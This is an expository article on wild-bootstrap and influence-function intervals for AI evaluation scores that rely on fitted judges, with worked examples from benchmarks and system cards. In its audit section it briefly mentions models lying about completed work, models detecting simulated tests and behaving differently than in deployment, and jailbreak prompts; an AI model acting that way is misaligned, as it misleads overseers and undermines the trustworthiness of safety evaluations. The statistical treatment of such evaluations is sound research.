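# The wild bootstrap of influence functions and the uncertainty of AI evaluations that rely on fitted judges and scoring models

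## Evaluation scores, fitted models and influence functions

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and summarizes the results in a score. The tasks are only a sample of those the evaluator could have used, so a careful report puts an interval around the score. Many scores also depend on a statistical model, which may correct for an automatic grader's mistakes or turn wins and losses into ratings. This model is estimated from limited data, so it adds error of its own. The wild bootstrap is one way to compute an interval for such a score. It takes each observation's estimated contribution to the score's error and repeatedly multiplies these contributions by random numbers, without refitting the statistical model. The contributions come from the influence function, and the interval's accuracy depends largely on which sources of error that function includes.

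### A judge, 1,000 answers and 200 human checks

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot answers correctly. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the developer uses a *judge*, a language model or classifier that grades outputs in place of a human. The judge grades 1,000 answers and passes 600 of them. The judge and human graders also both grade another 200 answers of the same kind. These 200 are the *calibration set*, which the developer can use to estimate the judge's errors. The human graders mark 100 of them correct and 100 incorrect. The judge passes 90 of the correct answers and rejects 70 of the incorrect ones, so its estimated sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) is 0.9 and its estimated specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects) is 0.7. The sample sizes and error rates come from a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*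 (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), while the 600 passes are illustrative.

The *target* is the population quantity that the score is meant to estimate, here the share of the chatbot's answers that are truly correct. An *estimator* is a rule for computing a guess at the target from the data. The obvious rule is to report the pass rate, 60%. But the pass rate estimates how often the judge approves of an answer, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out, and that is a different quantity. This judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so a chatbot with accuracy θ has an expected pass rate of 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.6 and solving gives θ = 0.5. In general, write $\hat p$ for the pass rate, $\hat s$ for the sensitivity and $\hat f$ for the share of incorrect answers that the judge passes, which is one minus the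 specificity. Then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978, which epidemiologists use to correct estimates of disease prevalence for an imperfect test. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and 0.6 here. With these error rates, the pass rate overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

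The evaluator must also choose a population for the target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimating generalized accuracy adds uncertainty from the selection of the benchmark's questions. The running case takes the wider universe as its target, as evaluators often do.

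A fresh draw of 1,000 answers would give a slightly different pass rate. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over such repeated draws. For a pass rate of 0.6 it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 57% to 63%. *Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the target, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Intervals computed this way contain the judge's long-run pass rate about 95% of the time, but if the chatbot's true accuracy is 50%, they almost never contain that accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated 21 levels of true accuracy, 10,000 times each. The raw interval had near-zero coverage at all but a few levels, while coverage for an interval around the corrected estimate stayed close to 95% at every level. Having the judge grade more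 answers makes the raw interval's coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the judge's pass rate instead of the true accuracy.

Even when every answer is graded correctly, the textbook formula needs a fair number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred items. The failure on such small evaluations is clearest when a model gets every question right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the confidence interval shrinks to a point.

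### Fixed judges and fitted components

An evaluation may turn answers into a score using a component that was not fitted for the purpose, one fitted on separate data, or one fitted on the evaluation data themselves. A confidence interval has to account for these cases differently.

The simplest case is an off-the-shelf language model with a set prompt. Its mistakes bias the score, but it adds no fitting error, because the developer would have used the same judge on any other draw of questions. It can still add noise if its verdicts change from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade the same answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in word choice) at zero. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts still flipped. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature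 from one to zero cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Most of this noise averages out over hundreds of items. Ayyagari's main judge produced the same set of top models in all ten runs, and the doubt about neighbouring ranks came mainly from the limited number of prompts. For the noisier judges, however, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. The evaluated chatbot's answers can also vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the noise of a finite sample of questions, which rerunning the same questions cannot reduce.

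The developer estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 200 answers, and another 200 would have given different values. These estimates make up a *nuisance model*, a model fitted to data only because the target cannot be computed without it. Where the judge gives a graded score instead of a verdict, the nuisance model may be a calibration map, a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected human labels. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit such a map by isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. They fit it on a small labelled slice of one system's answers and then apply it to the answers of other systems.

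Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, is a less obvious example. It models the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly as logistic(a(θ − b)), where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance rises with ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the a's and b's from the results of 102 language models on a public leaderboard. They then score new models with these values "treated as fixed". A different set of 102 models would have produced somewhat different difficulties, and therefore a different ability estimate for each new model.

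Evaluators can also fit the same kind of model to the results they are reporting. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) does this for part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. It estimates item difficulties and the abilities of 29 AI models together. Some of the estimated discriminations reached the fit's cap of 5, plausibly because 29 models are few for estimating two parameters per item.

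Leaderboards built on votes routinely get their scores from fitted models. LMArena, which ranks models by users' choices between pairs of answers, uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings. The model is fitted by logistic regression on the votes. Chatbot Arena, the project's leaderboard, then multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. If only one model's rating is of interest, its opponents' ratings are nuisance parameters estimated from the same votes.

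When the fitting data are independent of the test items, the variance from the fit adds to the variance from the test items. When the test items are also used for fitting, the two errors are correlated, and an interval has to account for that.

### The influence function

A complicated estimator is easier to handle if its error looks like the error of a plain average. Kennedy (2017), in *Semiparametric theory*, sets out the condition: the estimate minus the target must equal the average influence of the observations plus a smaller remainder,

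$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(Z_i) + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the i-th observation and φ is the *influence function*, which gives each observation's first-order contribution to the estimator's error. It has mean zero in the population and a finite variance. The remainder has to shrink faster than 1/√n. If the sample grows fourfold, the typical size of the average halves and the remainder eventually falls by more than half, so in large samples the average makes up nearly all of the error.

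For a mean the calculation takes one line. Suppose people had graded all 1,000 answers, with $Y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the estimate is the share of correct answers. Then

$$\bar Y - \theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - \theta),$$

so φ(Y) = Y − θ and there is no remainder at all. If 500 answers are correct, the estimated influence value of each correct answer is +0.5 and that of each incorrect answer −0.5. The average squared influence value is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points, the same as the textbook formula.

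A remainder appears as soon as the estimator bends. Take as the target θ², the chance that two independent answers are both correct, and estimate it by $\bar Y^2$. The error is

$$\bar Y^2 - \theta^2 = 2\theta(\bar Y - \theta) + (\bar Y - \theta)^2.$$

The influence function is 2θ(Y − θ), and the squared term is the remainder. At θ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the influence function term is typically about 0.016 and the remainder about 0.00025, which is small enough to ignore. The remainder may matter when samples are small or nuisance models converge slowly. *Refined Inference for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Non-Negligible Second-Order Remainders* (2026) deals with cases where it is too large to ignore.

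Kennedy notes that an estimator that satisfies the expansion has essentially one influence function, which fully determines its large-sample behaviour. By the central limit theorem, the standard error is the standard deviation of φ divided by √n. Two ways of correcting the same judge can therefore have different influence functions and different precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use influence functions to compare the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's pass rate by subtracting the average amount by which the judge's grades exceed the human grades in the calibration set.

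In the running example, the judge passed 120 of the 200 calibration answers and people passed 100, so the judge's pass rate on that set is ten points too high, and the prediction-powered estimate is also 50%. The estimate's error is the sum of two averages, one over the 1,000 judged answers and one over the 200 calibration answers, and each calibration answer has its own influence value. The standard error is 3.4 points, against 5.2 for Rogan–Gladen. The 200 human grades alone would give 3.5, so a judge this weak adds little precision. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise here, but Lee and colleagues show that it has the advantage of staying valid when the calibration and test sets have different shares of correct answers, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

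The ordinary bootstrap gives an interval without this algebra. The evaluator draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that some items repeat and others drop out. The evaluator then reruns the whole computation on it, refitting every nuisance model, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the spread over fresh samples. The statistician Yen-Chi Chen (2026) explains in *Multiplier bootstrap and multi-stage estimator* that this works if the quantity of interest changes smoothly with the distribution, because the resampled data are an independent sample from the observed distribution, which is close to the true one when the sample is large. Where a judge needs correcting, Fiedler resamples the test items and the calibration items separately. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting document pages into HTML, computes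 its leaderboard intervals by refitting a Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times on resampled pages. Refitting takes time, and LMArena has replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form interval, one of several changes that together made its ranking code more than 30 times faster. Resampling can also fail when labels are scarce, since a resample may contain no labelled items.

### Two questions about an interval

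An interval that ignores the error of fitting the judge can be much too narrow. If the developer in the running case takes the judge's estimated error rates as exact and divides the standard error of the pass rate by J, the result is 2.6 points. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive has two further terms, for the errors in specificity and sensitivity, which double the standard error to 5.2 points. Intervals based on 2.6 points would contain the true accuracy in only about two-thirds of repeated samples. Landesberg and Narayan found an even larger effect with labels on 5% of the answers, where uncertainty about the calibration map made up about 90% of the total variance. The wild bootstrap refits nothing, so it can capture this error only if the influence function has a part for the calibration data.

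The interval may not cover the target if the fitted model is wrong. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test answers as on the calibration answers, which may be false. Fiedler examined this on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. Its J was 0.09 on answers from one model, Gemma 3 12B, and 0.38 on answers from another, Qwen 2.5 7B. Comparing the two models with a single shared calibration gave a confidently negative result when the true difference was positive. In such a case, the interval may account for all the sampling error in the 200 labels and still lie in the wrong place, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make it narrower.

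## What benchmark and safety reports count as uncertainty

An interval reflects only the sources of error that its author lets vary. The developer in the running case could let the 1,000 answers vary, keep the judge's error rates fixed, and still report the result as a 95% interval. Evaluators who publish their results face the same choice, and a few reports from 2024 to 2026 show in some detail how they made it.

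### Questions, answers and the formula for a mean

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena's ratings but hardly any on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. Developers usually printed the best score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Meta's Llama 3 technical report did include intervals, though by Miller's analysis some were probably too wide and others too narrow.

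Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population. The score on a question then has two parts: x, the model's expected score on that question, and a random part with variance σ², which arises because the model may answer differently each time. The average over n questions has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}.$$

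Adding questions reduces both terms of the variance, while asking each question K times divides only the second term by K. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third. However many times each question is asked, the reduction can't exceed two-thirds.

Besides standard errors and repeated answers, Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error was three times the naive one on the reading test DROP, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Two models that answer the same questions should be compared question by question, because they tend to do worse on the same questions and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Finally,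 Miller recommends a power analysis to check in advance whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference of interest. The Llama 3 intervals ignored clustering, an error that narrows them, and used a formula for right-or-wrong scores even where answers earned partial credit, an error that widens them.

Both terms in the formula take the score on each question as given. If a grader marks a wrong answer as right, the score includes that mistake, and neither clustering nor repeated answers will reveal it. Miller notes that the evaluation framework Inspect has a built-in function for this standard error, but software that applies the formula has the same limitation, because the calculation is the same whether the scores came from people, an answer key or a language model. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used",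 and a score that passes through a fitted correction is such an estimator.

Chatbot Arena's ratings are different because an interval computed from the whole fit to the votes can include the error in the opponents' ratings. That interval is still computed as if the Bradley–Terry formula were correct.

### The unit that varies

Even with perfect grading, an interval depends on what the analyst treats as a random draw. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used a single set of results from 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, covering 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. They sampled 100 questions from each subject. They computed an interval for each model's rank by testing the model against every other model and counting its significant wins and losses.

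Grouping these data differently doesn't change the average difference between two models, but it greatly changes the standard error. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated each combination of subject, question and wording as a separate unit, they had 570,000 units and could clearly tell the models apart. When they used the 57 subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Using the wordings as units gave clear ranks again, even after they cut the number of wordings to 57. Most of the uncertainty about the ranking therefore comes from the choice of subjects. An analyst who wants to predict performance on new subjects needs the wider intervals, because the narrowest ones apply only to this set of questions and prompts.

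Under the reporting checklist appended to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which factors of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what assumptions they made. Its examples of factors are the train/test split, the initialization, the random drawing of some parameter and the overall run. They do not include a judge or a scoring model, though the wording does not exclude them.

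### Five bootstraps for repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same model raise a similar problem, which the job site Indeed studied by simulation in July 2026. Its simulated classifier assigned one of four labels, and the target was its accuracy on a single call, which was 70%. Indeed drew 2,000 datasets per setting and computed 5,000 bootstrap samples for each dataset. The table gives the results for 200 inputs with five runs each, except for the first scheme, which uses one run per input.

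| Scheme | How it forms a bootstrap sample | Coverage of 95% interval | Mean width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | Resample inputs, one run each | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Single-draw cluster | Resample inputs, pick one of the five runs for each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Cluster | Resample inputs, keep all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical | Resample inputs, then resample runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
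| Mode-aggregate | Take the most common label over five runs, then resample inputs | 0.0% | 8.9 |

The cluster bootstrap did best. It captures the randomness of the runs without resampling them, because each input it draws comes with its own five runs. Resampling the runs as well counts that noise roughly twice. The single-draw scheme overstates the uncertainty because it measures the spread of a one-run estimate but applies it to the average of five runs, which is more precise.

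The mode-aggregate intervals failed because they were centred on the accuracy of a majority vote, which is higher than that of a single call. With two labels, 70% accuracy and independent runs, for example, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. An evaluator who plans to deploy the majority vote would want that figure, but Indeed set out to estimate single-call accuracy.

These results exaggerate the benefit of rerunning for many real benchmarks. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between runs on the same input. With k runs, the interval is √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) times as wide as with a single run. In the simulation ρ was about 0.025, so five runs more than halved the width. Indeed's estimates from real data on MMLU-Pro ranged from about 0 to 0.9, and at ρ = 0.5 five runs would reduce the width by only 23%. The bootstrap was also unnecessary for plain accuracy, because a normal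 approximation computed from the input averages had 94.7% coverage and almost the same width.

The simulation has no grading error because the true labels are known, but Indeed's application to MMLU-Pro has some. It compared models' answers after written reasoning with their direct answers. On biology, reasoning appeared to lower the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 17.4 points, with a 95% interval from 14.8 to 19.9 points, based on 717 questions with five runs each.

 

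That interval treats the grader as fixed. The grader here was a text pattern that extracted the answer and marked a response wrong if it found none. Indeed reports that 31% of the model's reasoned responses were misformatted, against 2% of its direct ones. If the pattern rejected all of these, the model was right on about 67% of the remaining reasoned responses and 65% of the remaining direct ones. The misformatted responses may have been less accurate than the rest, so this does not prove that reasoning helped. But much of the apparent drop in accuracy may come from formatting errors, which the interval does not account for.

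### Margins in two system cards

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting intervals for some of their safety scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives the share of harmful requests to which a model responded harmlessly. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%). Neither the table nor its caption defines the ±, which could be a standard error or a 95% margin. The sizes are also hard to interpret, because under the textbook formula for independent responses the first margin would imply about a fifteenth as many responses as the second.

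Some margins extend beyond the possible range. Fable 5.1's harmless rate on child safety requests is 99.90% (± 0.15%), which puts the upper limit above 100%. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.12% (± 0.15%) for Claude Fable 5 on benign requests in the same area, which puts the lower limit below zero. Most scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin, although a model with no failures on 1,000 independent prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

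The grader's errors could easily be larger than these margins. Anthropic describes its grading of responses to harmful requests as deliberately conservative. The grader flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. If it caught every harmful response but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, Opus 5's true harmless rate would be 97.3%. That is one point above the reported rate, a difference six times the printed margin. The September card's classifier for lying about completed work has the opposite bias. It flags only clear-cut cases, so its rates probably understate the behaviour.

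Evaluations also change between reports. Fable 5's reported refusal rate was 0.12% in July and 0.45% (± 0.29%) in September. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine evaluation updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacker models wrote to get around a model's refusals. It gives none for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before this adjustment and trails it by 56.5 to 58.3 afterward. GPT-5.5 would still lead if the penalty were below about 1.4 points, and OpenAI uses penalties of 1.47 and 0.20 on two variants of the test. If the penalty is an estimate, the error in it matters for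 this comparison. It hardly matters for Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, because their answers are almost the same length.

Fitted scales appear in safety reports too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A day after publication, Anthropic revised the wording to distinguish its version from the public leaderboard.

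### One audit score, traced

Anthropic's September card also contains an automated behavioural audit, which shows how much uncertainty an interval can leave out. An investigator model probes the model under test in about 4,100 sessions, based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions. A judge model, Claude Mythos 5, scores each session on several dozen dimensions, including "misaligned behavior", a broad measure of cooperation with misuse and of harmful actions on the model's own initiative. Anthropic reports the average scores over all sessions with 95% intervals.

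An interval based on the spread of session scores reflects the variety of scenarios, the randomness of the investigator and the tested model, and any judge noise that varies between sessions. It would be too narrow if it treated all sessions as independent, because two investigators each ran the conversation scenarios once. If the two sessions that share a scenario have correlation ρ, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + ρ), or 22% when ρ is 0.5. Clustering by scenario would account for this correlation.

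Other errors would remain:

- **The scenarios.** Anthropic wrote most of them by hand to elicit revealing behaviour, so they are not a random sample of real use. Most sessions are in English, and few are very long.
- **The setting.** Flaws in a simulated environment can tip off the tested model, which may then behave differently than it would in deployment.
- **The investigators.** There were only two, Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards. A different investigator might find more problems, or fewer.
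- **The judge.** If Mythos 5 is consistently too lenient or too harsh, every session inherits the error. Mythos 5 is also one of the models in the comparison, so it judged its own behaviour.

Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Comparing models removes an error that is the same for all of them, but not one that varies between them. Fiedler's results on biology questions show that a judge's accuracy can differ sharply depending on which model wrote the answers.

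The audit has no fitting error, because Anthropic did not fit a correction to the judge. Each session's influence value is its score minus the average, so a wild bootstrap of the session scores would give essentially the same interval as the ordinary formula. That interval would leave out everything in the list above.

### Resampled items and fixed verdicts

In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write peer-review comments and had GPT-5.4 compare its output with that of other systems on 1,000 instances. The model scores one point for each win and half a point for each tie. To get a 95% interval for the win rate, they resample the instances and average the scores again, keeping GPT-5.4's verdicts fixed.

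GPT-5.4 gave ActReview a win rate of 84.4% against DeepReviewer-14B for how actionable its suggestions were. With 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, the sampling error in that average is at most about 2.3 points either way. On a subset of 200 instances, human annotators put the win rate at 77.3% and GPT-5.4 put it at 83.6%. This 6.3-point gap is itself uncertain by several points, but it is well outside the range that resampling the 1,000 verdicts would give.

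GPT-5.4 had also helped to create the training data and the rewards, so it might have favoured the resulting model. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude as the judge and got a win rate of 78.0%. Across all comparisons, however, the two judges' results were about equally close to people's, with average deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 points. Ma and colleagues treat differences of less than two points as trends unless other evidence supports them. They use the human labels to check the judge rather than to correct it, so their win rates, like Anthropic's audit scores, have no fitting error to report.

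### Why fitting error stays out, and when that is harmless

Cost is one reason to leave the judge uncorrected. Ma and colleagues limited human evaluation to 200 instances because of the expense. Having people score the 4,100 sessions in Anthropic's audit on three dozen dimensions would take about 150,000 scores per model. Without human labels, an evaluator cannot fit a correction or estimate its error.

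Correction also makes a result look less precise. In the running case, the standard error is 1.5 points for the raw pass rate and 5.2 points for the corrected accuracy. A reader who compares only the standard errors would prefer the raw score, although it estimates the wrong quantity.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by declaring the judge's score to be the target. The score then estimates how often this judge, with this prompt, would approve of the model's answers, and an interval that holds the verdict rules fixed is valid for that quantity. This is reasonable for tracking successive versions of a model, as long as the judge stays the same and its errors do not shift with the model. It is not reasonable if readers take the score to be the share of answers that are actually correct or safe.

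When a report does use a fitted component, leaving out the fitting error does little harm if the component was fitted on far more data than the test contains. The squares of independent errors add, so a fitting error a quarter the size of the sampling error widens the interval by only 3%, but if the two are equal, the interval should be 41% wider. Leaving out the fitting error is also harmless when it cancels in a comparison, as it nearly does when OpenAI's penalty is applied to two models whose answers are the same length.

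## How random multipliers turn influence values into an interval

The wild bootstrap imitates the effect of new data by randomly strengthening, weakening or reversing each observation's contribution to the score. The spread of the resulting scores measures the uncertainty.

### The algorithm and a four-question example

Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated*, wrote out the steps for estimating the effect of a treatment. The same steps work for any score with an influence function:

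1. Compute the estimate $\hat\theta$ once from the full data, fitting whatever nuisance models it needs.
2. Compute an influence value $\hat\varphi_i$ for every observation, with estimates in place of the unknown quantities in φ.
3. Draw multipliers $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, independent of each other and of the data, with mean zero and variance one. The simplest choice is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability.
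4. Add the average of the multiplied influence values to the estimate:

$$\hat\theta^* = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\hat\varphi_i.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Take the standard deviation of the perturbed estimates as the standard error. Alternatively, divide their interquartile range by 1.349, the interquartile range of a standard normal distribution.

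Matsouaka and colleagues estimate the standard error from the interquartile range of the draws, which a few extreme draws hardly affect, and extend the 95% interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. An evaluator can also use quantiles of the draws directly. The distribution of the differences $\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta$ approximates that of the unknown error $\hat\theta - \theta$, so subtracting the quantiles of these differences, $q_{0.975}$ and $q_{0.025}$, from $\hat\theta$ gives an interval from $\hat\theta - q_{0.975}$ to $\hat\theta - q_{0.025}$. *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2022) gives the equivalent formula for the ordinary bootstrap.

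If the influence function in step 2 has no term for fitting error, the multipliers cannot add one. *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2025) proves this for a family of goodness-of-fit tests, where a wild bootstrap has the wrong limiting distribution if it ignores parameter estimation.

Suppose a model answers four questions and scores 1, 1, 1 and 0. The estimate is 0.75 and the influence values are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. If the random signs are +, −, +, −, the multiplied values are 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Their average is 0.25, and adding it to the estimate gives a perturbed mean of 1.0. The signs −, +, +, + give an average of −0.125 and a perturbed mean of 0.625. There are 16 equally likely sign patterns, and the standard deviation of the perturbed mean over all of them is 0.217. One pattern, +, +, +, −, gives a mean of 1.125, which no set of right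 and wrong answers could produce. The perturbed means don't have to be possible scores, because they are used for their spread.

Four questions are too few for the interquartile rule, because the perturbed means take only seven values and each quartile falls on the border between two of them. Depending on the random draws, the rule gives a standard error of 0.19, 0.28 or 0.37.

### From residuals to influence values

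The method comes from linear regression, where C. F. Jeff Wu proposed perturbing residuals in 1986. The analyst fits the regression, multiplies each residual by a random number, adds the result back to the fitted value and refits. Each residual stays with its own observation, so the method still works when some observations are noisier than others. Shuffling the residuals would spread the noise of the most variable observations over all the others. Regina Liu developed the theory in 1988 and Enno Mammen in 1993. With random signs, k observations can yield up to $2^k$ artificial datasets. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) traces Mammen's name "wild bootstrap" to this "unreasonable property".

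For least squares, the refit turns out to be unnecessary. Write $x_i$ for the predictors of observation i and $\hat\varepsilon_i$ for its residual. Refitting the coefficients to the perturbed outcomes gives

$$\hat\beta^* = \hat\beta + \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i x_i\,\xi_i\hat\varepsilon_i = \hat\beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \xi_i\hat\varphi_i,$$

where $\hat\varphi_i = \big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top\big)^{-1}x_i\hat\varepsilon_i$ is the influence value of observation i on the coefficients. Perturbing residuals and perturbing influence values are therefore the same operation here. The four-question example is a regression on a constant. With the signs +, −, +, −, the artificial scores are 1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their mean is again 1.0.

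For other estimators the two operations differ, and an analyst who has an influence function does not need to generate artificial data. Patrick Kline and Andres Santos used this approach in 2012, perturbing the terms of the equations that define an estimator. *Program Evaluation and Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Data* (2013) extends the idea to estimators that rely on nuisance models fitted by machine learning. Under the paper's conditions, the distribution of the perturbations, given the data, approaches the large-sample distribution of the estimator's error.

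The residual form is still used, for example by Chandak and colleagues in a safety test for decision policies in a changing environment. Their algorithm fits a trend to a policy's past results and perturbs the errors around the trend to get an interval for future performance. A new policy replaces the old one only if the new policy's lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound. In a simulated recommender system with drifting user interests, the rate of harmful updates was 4.7% to 6.6%, close to the 5% target. A version that assumed no drift had a rate of 12% to 20%, though that comparison tests the trend model more than the bootstrap.

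*TabCUQ* (Shi, Liu and Guo, 2026) perturbs the outcomes in a small table of labelled examples that a pretrained network reads before making a prediction. The network's weights stay fixed, but it has to process the table again for every draw. In the experiments, the wild bootstrap estimated the spread of the predictions fairly well, while the ordinary bootstrap greatly overstated it. Coverage was still too low because the network's predictions from small tables were biased. On seven real tasks, average coverage was between 61% and 84%, judged against models fitted to much larger samples. Shi and colleagues then widened each interval on both sides by the largest shift that any perturbation had caused. This raised coverage to at least 97% but made the intervals about twice as wide as those computed from the true bias and variance.

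### For one score, the plug-in variance again

The spread of the perturbed estimates has a simple formula. Once the data are in hand, the influence values are constants and only the multipliers vary. The multipliers are independent with variance one, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta^* \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\varphi_i^2\operatorname{Var}(\xi_i) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\varphi_i^2\right).$$

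The right-hand side is the *plug-in variance*, the average squared influence value divided by the sample size. In the example, the average square is 0.1875. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives 0.217, the same figure the 16 sign patterns gave. For a single score, the evaluator can therefore get this number faster from the one-line formula than from the wild bootstrap.

With normal multipliers, the equivalence is complete. As *Model-free Study of Ordinary Least Squares Linear Regression* (2018) points out, a weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal, so the draws are exactly normal. With other multipliers, the central limit theorem makes the draws roughly normal, as long as a few observations don't dominate the sum.

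Simulation also adds noise that the formula does not have. If the draws are roughly normal, a standard deviation computed from 200 of them has a random error of about 5%, and the version based on the interquartile range has an error of about 8%. With 1,000 draws, these errors fall to about 2% and 4%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 200 draws in their simulations for *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects*.

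Matsouaka and colleagues suggest that the draws could also be used to reduce bias, by doubling the original estimate and subtracting the average perturbed estimate. When the multipliers have mean zero, that average equals the original estimate apart from simulation noise, so the correction only adds noise.

*Wild Bootstrap Inference for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Random Effects* (2026) reports both bootstrap and closed-form standard errors, partly to check its shortcut of not refitting the model in each draw. If the shortcut is linear in the multipliers, the two sets of standard errors will agree even if the shortcut is inaccurate. Only a comparison with full refits or fresh simulated data could reveal an error in it.

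### Many scores at once

Multipliers become useful when an evaluation reports several scores. Suppose a second model answers the same four questions and scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its influence values are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and its standard error is 0.25. The evaluator draws one multiplier per question and applies it to both models' influence values. With the signs +, −, +, −, the first model's perturbed mean is 1.0 and the second's is 0.5, a difference of 0.5.

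Using the same multipliers for every model preserves the correlation between their scores. By the same calculation as before, the covariance of two perturbed scores is the sum of the products of their influence values, divided by n². The difference of 0.25 between the two models then has a standard error of 0.217. Separate multipliers for each model would remove the correlation and raise the standard error to 0.331. Shared multipliers carry out the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends for every pair of models at once.

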